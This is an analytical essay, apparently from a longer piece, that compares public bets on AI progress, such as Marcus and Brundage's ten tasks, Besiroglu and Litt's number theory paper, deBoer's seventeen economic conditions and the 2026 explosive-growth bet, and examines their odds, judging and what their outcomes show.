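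AI's programming ability has continued to improve quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results from November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's original measurements showed task length doubling every four months. If that pace continued until the end of 2027, task length would double about three more times, an eightfold increase.

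The same summary reports that METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. It attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Only part of the code task can be checked this way. Automatic tests can reveal bugs but can't usually prove there are none, and an AI working from a non-expert's description also has to find out what that person wants.

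Results on office work suggest that the word "reliably" will be an obstacle. Business Standard reports OpenAI's own scores for Astra as 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating work with several steps. In an older study, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave AI systems real freelance projects, including some in game development. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that a panel of 40 judges found at most 2.5% of any system's work acceptable to a reasonable client. Those systems are now more than a year out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to 2027, but it shows how low a score can be when people judge the finished product.

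The proof task suits current methods better because a proof checker can immediately reject a faulty translation, so the AI can keep trying until one passes. Somebody still has to confirm that the translated theorem is the one in the paper, because the checker can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Around the start of the bet, in January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance that AI would do this task before 2030, though their question uses the original wording and allows two more years than the bet.

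The requirement of 20 out of 20 is severe. An AI that translates 95% of papers correctly would pass only about 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance of passing. A paper with a false proof could also make the AI fail, so the judges would have to replace any such paper. Even so, the amendment probably helps Brundage, because Litt and Davis replaced the word "arbitrary" with a test that somebody could run.

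According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The result suggests that the model can follow very advanced mathematics. But the proof task requires formalizing every step of someone else's argument, while FrontierMath problems require only an answer.

### Work of prize-winning caliber

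The three remaining tasks will probably decide the bet, and all three use the word "caliber". An AI has to write books as good as Pulitzer Prize winners but doesn't have to win the prize, so somebody has to decide whether its books are good enough. Even the people who award the prize don't always agree. In 2012 the fiction jury nominated three finalists, but the Pulitzer board could not reach a majority for any of them and gave no award.

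Several readers thought the standard was too high for a bet about general intelligence. One said that any of the three achievements would verge on superintelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. This is a fair criticism of the tasks as a definition of AGI, since almost no human could do them, but it does not make the bet unfair to Brundage, who accepted the tasks and offered ten-to-one odds on them.

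Another reader thought the book and screenplay tasks were feasible if human judges decided the result. They would read a mix of AI and human works they had never seen, and the AI would pass if they grouped one of its texts with the award winners. A blind test is a good idea, but a single success isn't enough. If judges mistake an ordinary manuscript for a prize winner 20% of the time, an AI that submits ten ordinary manuscripts has about an 89% chance of passing. It would be better to have the judges read unpublished work by prize-winning authors, other professional authors and the AI, and to pass the AI if they picked its work as prize-winning about as often as the prize winners'.

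The terms also require "books, fiction and non-fiction", so an excellent novel alone would not be enough. Non-fiction may be harder, because many prize-winning histories and biographies depend on years in archives or on interviews with people who have never talked about the events before. An AI could send emails and make phone calls, but it would need a person to go through boxes of letters that no one has scanned.

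Screenplays look like Brundage's best chance of the three, because they are much shorter than books and don't require original research. With $1 million of computing, an AI could write thousands of drafts, so it might not matter if most were mediocre, but it would have to recognize the best one. METR's November results, as Newsroom America describes them, are discouraging on this point, because models fell short of human performance when scoring philosophical arguments for quality. Philosophy differs from drama, but both require the kind of judgment that a computer can't check.

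People could choose among the drafts instead. Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, enough to read 200 screenplays at two hours each. But the task allows only "little or no human involvement", and picking one script out of 200 is a large part of a producer's job. The terms don't specify how this condition fits with the allowance of ten person-weeks. The task becomes considerably easier if the judges let people spend that time on any kind of help, including choosing among drafts, rather than only on setting up the system.

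There is some evidence about less ambitious creative work. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence set a high-end target for 2026 of an AI that could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure or visual novel at least as good as particular well-regarded games. When the blogger checked during the year, two AI models, Sol and Fable, both judged that AI had pretty clearly not done this yet. They judged an easier target probably met, citing visual novels on sale that are claimed to be almost entirely AI-made, but the blogger suspected that people had done more of the work on those than the sellers suggested. AI models are questionable judges of AI work, though their judgment on the harder target was unfavorable to AI.

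Most of the claims about scientific discovery come from developers. In 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time and gave it to one of the company's models, which produced a solution twelve hours later. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman said the physicist thought that humanity might never have solved the problem. Even if that is accurate, the physicist chose the problem, and solving a hard problem does not necessarily shift a paradigm. AI has also proved new theorems, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a great theorem counts as a scientific discovery.

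One reader argued that a specialized AI could do the discovery task, because the people who built AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had just won a Nobel Prize. But those people chose the problem, designed the system and trained it on decades of laboratory results. AlphaFold also resembles the single-purpose systems that the bet excludes.

A small test by METR is closer to what the task requires. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation is far easier than making a Nobel-caliber discovery, but both start with thinking of something worth doing. The test also had no answer key, unlike the benchmarks on which Astra did well.

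The judges will also have less time than the Nobel committees, which often wait decades to see whether a discovery matters. A result from late 2027 would have had a few months of scrutiny at most, and other scientists would barely have begun to adopt a new paradigm. Brundage therefore needs either a discovery whose importance experts recognize at once or judges who are willing to guess.

### Marcus's forecast for 2025

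In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, the first year of the bet. He added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI had reliably solved none of them.

Marcus graded this forecast himself a year later in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, writing, "No system solved more than 4 (or maybe any)." He also counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year as correct. An independent review, *2025 in AI predictions*, marked the forecast correct too, judging that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not four of the ten.

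This success is weak evidence about who will win the bet. AI could have done four tasks in the first year without proving Marcus wrong, and he counted only what a single system could do, which is stricter than the bet. Brundage also had not forecast that AI would do five tasks in 2025. In a prediction from that year, collected in the same review, he expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", which he called a very rough estimate. That prediction only just supports his side of the bet, because an AI that was superhuman at seven of the ten tasks and hopeless at the other three would fit it, yet Brundage would lose.

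If AI could do one of the tasks at the end of 2025, it needed to manage seven more by the end of 2027. This is conceivable, because several of them could become possible at about the same time once models were reliable enough. Better factual accuracy, for example, would help with films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs.

### What Marcus made of Astra

Marcus predicted in the same end-of-year essay that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He had agreed that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so he presumably still expected to win. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, he wrote that it would be great to see whether the system could make progress on any of the ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them, according to a passage quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

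Marcus is a party to the bet and didn't describe any tests of the individual tasks. His statement may well be true of complete, public demonstrations. But the bet is about whether a task is feasible at a modest cost. An AI may be able to do a task that nobody has paid to demonstrate, and the novel task could easily be one.

Others went much further than Brundage. Brockman told reporters at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model that created AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión, Marcus replied that such announcements muddy the debate unless the speaker first defines AGI. Earlier in the year, Huang had accepted a definition that only required an AI agent to create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. The bet also has vague terms, but both sides can at least argue about the same ten tasks.

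Despite his reputation as a skeptic, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was a genuine advance if early reports were right. He was struck by how it played the ARC-AGI-3 games, writing itself compact notes in its own code that recorded the level, the positions and lengths of the moving parts, and what each control did. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability would be outside the test, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

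A scaling proponent could argue from those notes that a neural network may have learned to write symbols because they helped it win, without the change in how people build AI that Marcus expected symbols to require. OpenAI has not explained enough about how Astra works for outsiders to tell which account is closer to the truth, and Marcus complained about this. If a later model of the same kind wins the bet for Brundage, Marcus could lose his $2,000 and still claim that the model succeeded because of symbols.

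## Later bets on program synthesis, research mathematics and the economy

### Deep learning against program synthesis

Researchers had already argued over whether a neural network that writes programs counts for or against deep learning. The argument was about ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that preceded the games Astra played. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. AI researcher François Chollet designed the puzzles in 2019, and in 2024 he and software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize to reward people for solving them.

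Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone would not be enough. They wanted to add program synthesis, in which a computer searches for an explicit program that solves the task. For a grid puzzle, that means finding a program that gets every example right and then running it on the new grid. A neural network can help by suggesting which programs to try first. So Knoop is a deep-learning skeptic in much the same sense as Marcus.

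Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on a private set of puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, short of the 85% target. Some successful entries used neural networks to guide a search for programs, but the team that scored 55.5% trained its network further on each new puzzle before answering it. Cole and Osman (2025) defended that method in *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* and called deep learning the most effective strategy known.

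In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a similar set, using far more computing power than the contest allowed. Chollet guessed that o3 searched among many possible chains of reasoning, which he regarded as a kind of program search in words. If he was right, both scaling proponents and skeptics could cite the result as support for their views.

Tamay Besiroglu, who had bet on slow progress in 2022, apparently took the side of deep learning against Knoop. In February 2025 Manifold listed a market on their "Deep Learning vs Program Synthesis bet" that gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning. The market's title doesn't include a threshold, deadline, odds or judge, so we can't tell from the scores above who is ahead. o3 may have settled the bet if the two men agreed on a target score for any neural network. If they excluded systems that search for programs, they would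 first have to decide whether o3 is one.

### A leading paper in number theory

Besiroglu's March 2025 bet with Daniel Litt has much clearer terms. Litt is the University of Toronto mathematician whose concerns led Marcus and Brundage to amend their proof task. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, Besiroglu (2025) bet that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* was publishing in 2025. The *Annals* is one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics. The AI must work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will judge the outcome.

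Litt gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds, so Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even, and Besiroglu needed 25%. Eleven months later Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). If he had found the original odds acceptable, his estimate of the chance that AI would succeed had risen from at most 25% to more than 50%, with four years left in the bet.

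Marginal Revolution says people generally see Litt as a skeptic who pushes back at hype. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* calls him sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic, which fits his change of mind better. He bet against one achievement by a particular date and did not claim that deep learning could never produce it.

The two men describe the standard slightly differently. Litt recalls it as the level of "the best few papers published in 2025", and doesn't mention number theory. The *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year, so the best few would be a higher standard. Since Litt is the judge, his reading could decide a close case. Like Caplan, he has a stake in his ruling, but he has said publicly that he expects to lose.

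The budget could also matter, because failed attempts add to the cost of a successful paper. If each attempt costs $5,000 and one in 50 reaches the required standard, a successful paper costs $250,000 on average, well over the limit. Somebody also has to find the successful paper, and if mathematicians do so by reading all 50, the AI has not worked autonomously.

A test called First Proof gave some early evidence. Mathematicians took ten lemmas (intermediate results used to prove larger theorems) from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, as did six from a Google DeepMind system, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Each system solved several that the other couldn't, so together they solved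 at least eight if the disputed proof is right. Litt said the performance was "higher than I expected". But people had chosen the lemmas and knew what they were for, whereas writing a leading paper usually also requires finding the question and the intermediate steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of results. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per question. These solutions are closer to what Besiroglu needs, because the *Annals* often publishes solutions to well-known problems, and telling an AI which famous problem to attempt is arguably not detailed guidance. OpenAI warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October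 2026). Besiroglu needs only one number theory paper that Litt agrees is correct, important and within the budget.

Manifold traders were less sure than Litt's comment might suggest. They gave Besiroglu a 56% chance of winning in December 2025 and 63% the following April, before the October results.

### Forecasts without a counterparty

Richard Ren and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety are more confident than the traders. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% chance that AI would be able to write such a paper by the end of 2029, with the same budget and with Litt as judge. At that probability, each dollar staked on Besiroglu's side of the bet would earn an average profit of $2.40.

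Ren and Khoja's list is a set of forecasts rather than bets. They wrote that they were "willing to place" each probability, as if offering to bet, but they named no stakes or counterparty and invited people who disagreed to publish their own predictions. Their exact probabilities can still be more informative than a bettor's odds. For example, they gave only a 40% chance that AI would outperform most mathematicians in every area of research by the end of 2028, which shows how much easier they thought it would be for AI to produce one excellent paper.

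### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer challenged Alexander to bet on the economy. A passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten gives the stake as $5,000 and the payout date as 14 February 2029. DeBoer wrote that he would take extreme claims about AI seriously only when people could show him the effects, and that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. He compared current forecasts to the wild predictions scientists made about the Human Genome Project. Like Caplan, he argued mostly from the history of technology, though he also said AI systems have no model of the world.

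DeBoer would win only if all seventeen of his conditions held on the payout date. The table lists each condition and the chance traders gave it in April 2026 on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. "BLS" is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and changes are measured from February 2026.

| Condition | Chance it holds |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labor force | 87% |
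| No BLS occupational category has lost 50% or more of its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% lower and 35% higher | 86% |
| Labor productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is 2–35% | 88% |
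| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The real median wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school education | 87% |
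| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

Most of these limits are very wide. US unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, and deBoer could win even with unemployment above that peak. If people work the same number of hours, productivity and GDP rise by about the same percentage, so an AI boom would break the 20% productivity limit long before the 35% GDP limit.

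The occupational condition is the weakest because deBoer didn't specify what a category is. The BLS has 22 broad groups of occupations and more than 800 detailed ones, such as interpreters and translators. If each detailed occupation had an independent 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs, the chance that none of 800 would do so would be about 45%. For the 22 broad groups at the same odds, it would be about 98%. In *zeshen's Shortform*, the forum user zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

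The probabilities in the table would give deBoer about an 8% chance of winning if all seventeen conditions were independent. But a single depression or AI boom could break several limits at once. His chance would be highest, at 71%, if the other conditions failed only when the occupational condition did. Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him 61% in February, so they seem to have expected the failures to overlap heavily.

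A commenter there who refused to trade on the question called the bet self-contradictory. Growth just inside deBoer's limits would be extraordinary and would support Alexander's view of AI, but deBoer would still win. Alexander could win because one small occupation had shrunk in an otherwise ordinary economy.

### Alexander's reply

According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten. DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which somebody makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. They had not agreed on terms when the interview appeared on 18 February.

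The complaint has some force, because Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and three years is long enough to test that. But a scenario can be worth writing about without being more likely than not. If deBoer was offering even odds, Alexander could expect to profit only if the chance that at least one condition would fail was above 50%. At the traders' estimate of 39%, his expected loss would have been $1,100. He could have declined for that reason and still expected AI to have enormous effects by the mid-2030s.

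A ten-year bet would have needed new limits, since GDP growth of just over 3% a year would exceed the 35% ceiling within a decade, even without AI. DeBoer would also have had to wait until 2036 to collect, when few people would remember what either man had claimed.

### Ability and economic effect

In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's reasons for choosing economic indicators. DeBoer considered economic terms more or less objective, while people could keep changing what they meant by AGI. He also thought that if AI were about to revolutionize everything, the economy should show massive disruption.

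DeBoer was right that official statistics are easier to judge than "intelligence", but the outcome of a bet on them depends on much more than what AI can do. Before AI can put large numbers of accountants out of work, it has to do their work reliably and cheaply, their employers have to reorganize around it, and regulators and clients have to accept the results. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2028, and a 25% chance that, if it can, employers will replace enough people by February 2029 to break one of deBoer's limits. That makes the chance of AI breaking a limit only 15%, so she should side with deBoer on this bet even though she expects AI to make huge progress.

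A forecast quoted on Astral Codex Ten, apparently Alexander's, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". A reader who tried to turn the forecast into a bet asked for 3:1 odds that employment in knowledge-based fields would fall by 5%. The forecast is about what AI is able to do, so such an AI could exist by the deadline while most knowledge workers still had their jobs.

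Unemployment is a particularly indirect measure, because people who lose one job often find another. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* describes an accepted bet to be settled by official US unemployment figures. One reader argued there that unemployment would exceed 8% only if AI replaced people so fast that they couldn't find other work, even in the boom AGI created. DeBoer's limit is more than twice that 8%.

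The economy can also change dramatically without any change in what AI can do. A war, a pandemic or a financial crisis could cost deBoer his $5,000, because his conditions don't require AI to be the cause. DeBoer pointed out that companies have an incentive to blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons.

Bets on the AI industry have a similar weakness, because revenue doesn't reliably track capabilities. Investors can pay for computing before AI is useful enough to justify the expense, and a price war could cut revenue while the models kept improving. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that a crash would come by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins if at least two of three conditions are met: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data-center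 revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. A crash on these terms now looks very unlikely. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026).

### The 2026 bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 five people agreed to a much larger bet, on economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, that US real GDP per person would grow at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of the other two. At these 4:1 odds, the side betting on fast growth needs a 20% chance of winning to break even.

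Moll and Ho lose if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the previous peak keeps a recovery from counting as a boom. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and rose to 104 a year later, it would have grown by almost 16% in that year but be only 4% above the old peak. The population figure must count only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

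The threshold is extremely high. The US economy last grew this fast while mobilizing for the Second World War. Moll and Ho would win even if income per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, which would multiply it by about 2.5. That would not be a normal economy by any reasonable standard, and deBoer's conditions would almost certainly fail along the way. A win for Moll and Ho would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had large economic effects. If they lost, the growth would be very hard to explain without AI, although the terms don't require anyone to show that AI caused it.

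Neither side pays until the bet is settled, so both can use their money in the meantime. The amounts rise with inflation. The drawback is that each bettor has only the other's promise to pay, and Ho could owe $200,000 before adjusting for inflation.

If the fast-growth side won, they would also be paid in a much richer country, where an extra dollar might matter less to them. If a dollar won there were worth half as much to Albanie as a dollar lost in an ordinary economy, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. MacAskill's $40,000 in winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, but only after explosive growth had begun.

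## What the terms and outcomes show when the bets are compared

The table compares ten bets that both sides accepted. The side that bet on AI comes first in each row, and the break-even probability is the chance of winning that side needed to avoid an expected loss, ignoring interest.

| Made | Parties | Claim | Break-even probability | Deadline | Judge | Met or conceded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
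| Feb 2022 | Yudkowsky v. Christiano | AI wins IMO gold | No stake (forecasts of 16% and 8%) | 2025 contest | The bettors | Met July 2025 | Yudkowsky won |
| Apr 2022 | Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones | 50% | 1 Jan 2026 | None named | Conceded Mar and Dec 2023; met July 2025 | Tomás B. won |
| Apr 2022 | Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones | 75% | 1 Jan 2030 | None named | Conceded Mar and Dec 2023; met July 2025 | Helm-Burger won |
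| June 2022 | Alexander v. Vitor | Three of five image prompts | 50% | 1 June 2025 | Gwern, if disputed | Met 1 June 2025 | Alexander won |
| Jan 2023 | Barnett v. Caplan | A's on five of six economics midterms | 50% | 30 Jan 2029 | Caplan, with appeal to Tabarrok | Neither | Open |
| Early 2023 | A LessWrong user v. Vassar | AI wins IMO gold | 50% | "By 2026" | Zvi Mowshowitz, if disputed | Met July 2025 | The user won |
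| Dec 2024 | Brundage v. Marcus | Eight of ten tasks | 91% | End of 2027 | An agreed panel | Neither | Open |
| Mar 2025 | Besiroglu v. Litt | A leading number theory paper for $100,000 | 25% | Mar 2030 | Litt | Neither | Open; Litt expects to lose |
| 2025 | Druggan v. ludwigABAP | AI produces interesting mathematical research | 50% | 31 Dec 2030 | Litt | Neither | Open |
| Aug 2026 | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US output per person grows 15% in a year | 20% | End of 2033 | Official statistics | Neither | Open |

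*2025 in AI predictions* includes a bet between Michael Druggan and the user ludwigABAP. Each staked $1,000 on whether Litt will say, on the last day of 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematical research. The table leaves out bets on unemployment, a market crash and the end of the world, as well as Besiroglu's bet with Mike Knoop, whose terms are unclear.

### How soon the outcomes were clear

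The side that bet on AI won all five settled bets, but mostly late in their terms. The gold medals of July 2025 came at the last contest that Christiano's forecast covered. On a looser reading, the forecast ran to the end of that year, and 88% of its period had passed. Tomás B.'s bet was also 88% of the way through its term when it was won, and Vassar's was a little over 80%. Helm-Burger's bet had the same milestones as Tomás B.'s but ran four years longer, so only 42% of its term had passed. Alexander and Vitor's bet ran its full three years.

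These percentages partly reflect when the tests took place. The Olympiad happens once a year, so no AI could have won gold that March. Alexander and Vitor had agreed on a single test date for their bet. If Alexander was right that Imagen 3 passed in December 2024, AI could do the task about 83% of the way through that bet's period.

Concessions came much sooner. Barnett conceded 25% of the way through the shorter bet and 12% through the longer one, and Besiroglu conceded at 46% and 22%. Caplan didn't concede, but he put his chance of winning at 10–15% when GPT-4 got its first A, only 3% of the way through his six-year bet.

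The date of a concession depends on the loser's temperament as well as on progress in AI. Conceding a $500 bet with a 10% chance of winning costs $100 on average, since the bettor gives up a one-in-ten chance of being $1,000 better off. Barnett was apparently willing to pay about that much to settle the matter, while Caplan preferred to wait.

The side that appears to be winning can also try to end a bet early. In Remmelt and Marcus's bet on an AI crash, the side betting against a crash asked for payment months before the deadline. One condition for a crash was that Anthropic's revenue for the year fall below $400 million. By February 2026, its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, a rate that would bring in $400 million in less than two weeks. But a crash requires two of three conditions, so this alone did not strictly decide the bet.

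Among the open bets, Caplan and Barnett's is 61% of the way through its term, Marcus and Brundage's 59%, and Besiroglu and Litt's a little over 30%, while the growth bet has barely begun. Litt was only 18% of the way through his five-year bet when he wrote that he expected to lose.

A bettor can also win on the written terms without winning on the question people thought the bet was about. Readers of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, have brought up his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but formally left on 31 January 2020, so Caplan won by a month. Barnett, by contrast, conceded partly because he didn't want to win on a technicality.

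### How the counting rules favored one side

Most of these bets combine several tests or allow several attempts. The next table shows the success rate AI would need on each test or attempt to give its side an even chance of winning, if they were all equally hard and independent. It includes deBoer's offer to Alexander for comparison.

| Rule | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| At least one of deBoer's seventeen economic limits broken | 4% per limit |
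| Three of five prompts, ten pictures each | 7% per picture |
| Gold at any of four Olympiads | 16% per contest |
| Two of seven milestones | 23% per milestone |
| A's on five of six exams | 74% per exam |
| Eight of ten tasks | 74% per task |

A system that got more than nine pictures in ten wrong could still have an even chance of winning the bet for Alexander, while an AI that earned an A on two exams out of three would probably lose the bet for Barnett. If AI were to win the first bet and lose the second, the rules alone could explain the difference, so those results by themselves would not show that AI was better at pictures than at economics.

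Odds can make up for a rule that works against one bettor. Barnett and Besiroglu asked for 3:1 on the longer version of a bet whose rule worked against them. Brundage accepted a rule that required AI to succeed at most of the tasks, yet he also gave 10:1 odds. As far as the published terms show, DeBoer asked for no odds, although he had to be right seventeen times. Kling thought the rule worked against DeBoer but still gave him about a 60% chance of winning because most of the limits were so wide.

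It also matters who picks the best attempt. Under Alexander's rule, people looked through ten pictures for a correct one, so the model didn't have to identify it. Christiano let a system explore a hundred approaches, but it had to choose one proof to submit. Google's model likewise chose among its own 256 solutions when it passed the MATH milestone. Recognizing a good answer is part of mathematical ability, so a rule tests more of that ability when the machine makes the choice than when a judge does.

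### How wording gave power to the judges

Bettors can be precise about national statistics. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses one named series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter, and revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet. They left only one thing to decide later, which is who will arbitrate if the bureau drops the series or another dispute arises.

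Nobody can write a comparable rule for whether a painted ball is red. In 2022 most of Surge AI's raters saw the robot's basketball as orange and counted it as an error. In 2025 Gwern accepted a similar ball because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Both rulings may be reasonable, but they apply the word "red" differently. The inconsistency didn't change the winner in either year, since Imagen failed the farmer prompt for other reasons and GPT-4o could have failed it and still passed four prompts.

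A wide margin can't protect the bet between Marcus and Brundage in the same way. The word "caliber" appears in three of its ten tasks, and Brundage loses if AI fails more than two. Marcus and Brundage give the judges "broad discretion" and invite them to rule on how general the successful systems are. Two sensible panels could judge the same novels and screenplays at the end of 2027 and name different winners.

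Four bettors have judged their own bets or said how they expect to judge them. Alexander declared himself the winner in 2022 but had to retract the claim. He had counted three prompts as correct, while the raters counted one. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Caplan gave GPT-4 two A's, and Litt says he expects to lose.

So three of the four decided against their own interest, but their cases were easier. Olympiad coordinators had graded Google's gold-medal proofs, and GPT-4's first A was 13 points above the cutoff, so neither Christiano nor Caplan had much room to favor himself. Alexander had to decide whether a globe on a llama counted as a bell. Bias is most likely to change the result in an ambiguous case like that, and Litt may face one if a paper is good but not clearly among the year's best.

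### How much evidence the bets provide

The five wins out of five are weaker evidence than they look, because four of them met their written terms on the same weekend. The medals of July 2025 decided both Olympiad bets and gave Tomás B. and Helm-Burger their second milestone. Both winning systems scored exactly the gold threshold. If each had failed one more problem, Christiano would have won, and probably Vassar too. Tomás B. would have reached his deadline with the MATH score and two milestones open to dispute.

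If one observer had given each of the five winning claims a 25% chance and another had given each a 50% chance, five independent successes would favor the second observer's estimates by 32 to 1, or five bits. Counting the claims about the medal as one leaves two successes, which lowers the ratio to 4 to 1, or two bits. Even that overstates the evidence, because image models and mathematical models both improved as companies spent more on computing and found better ways to train them. Someone who had learned from GPT-4o's pictures in June 2025 that progress was fast should have been less surprised by the medals in July.

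The open bets overlap as well. A number theory paper good enough to win for Besiroglu by March 2030 would almost certainly also win Druggan's bet, which requires interesting research and ends nine months later. Litt judges both bets, and his advice led to the easier version of Marcus and Brundage's proof task.

Some of the same people also made several of these bets, so the later bets are not independent of the earlier ones. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu bet against people who expected faster progress. Each later bet in favor of AI. Barnett bet against Caplan when Barnett already expected to lose the 2022 bet, and Besiroglu bet against Litt after conceding it. Neither man belongs to a fixed camp. In 2025 Barnett wrote that he didn't expect US growth to exceed 15% in any year through 2029, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, which puts him close to Moll and Ho on the growth bet.

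### Which disagreements became bets

Bets also require someone to accept the terms, and this seems to have hidden most of the skeptics' successes. Alexander declined Marcus's 2022 proposal about GPT-4's failures because he expected Marcus to win. Musk ignored the 2024 offer, which Marcus and Hankejh would have won. That same year the programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant. *2025 in AI predictions* judges his prediction false and doesn't name anyone who accepted the bet.

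The same review grades twelve predictions about 2025. Its author judges nine too optimistic about AI, one too pessimistic, one partly right and one, by Marcus, correct, but warns that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Still, enthusiasts were usually wrong when they made sweeping claims about the next year, whereas skeptics lost bets that named a task and a date.

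Another reason to expect AI to do well in bets is that the tasks that are easiest to bet on are often the ones on which it improves fastest. Two people who distrust each other's judgment need a task with a clear answer, such as an exam, a proof or a benchmark, and developers need the same for reinforcement learning. On Barnett and Besiroglu's list, AI had reached the mathematical milestones by July 2025, but no robot had demonstrated the dishes task.

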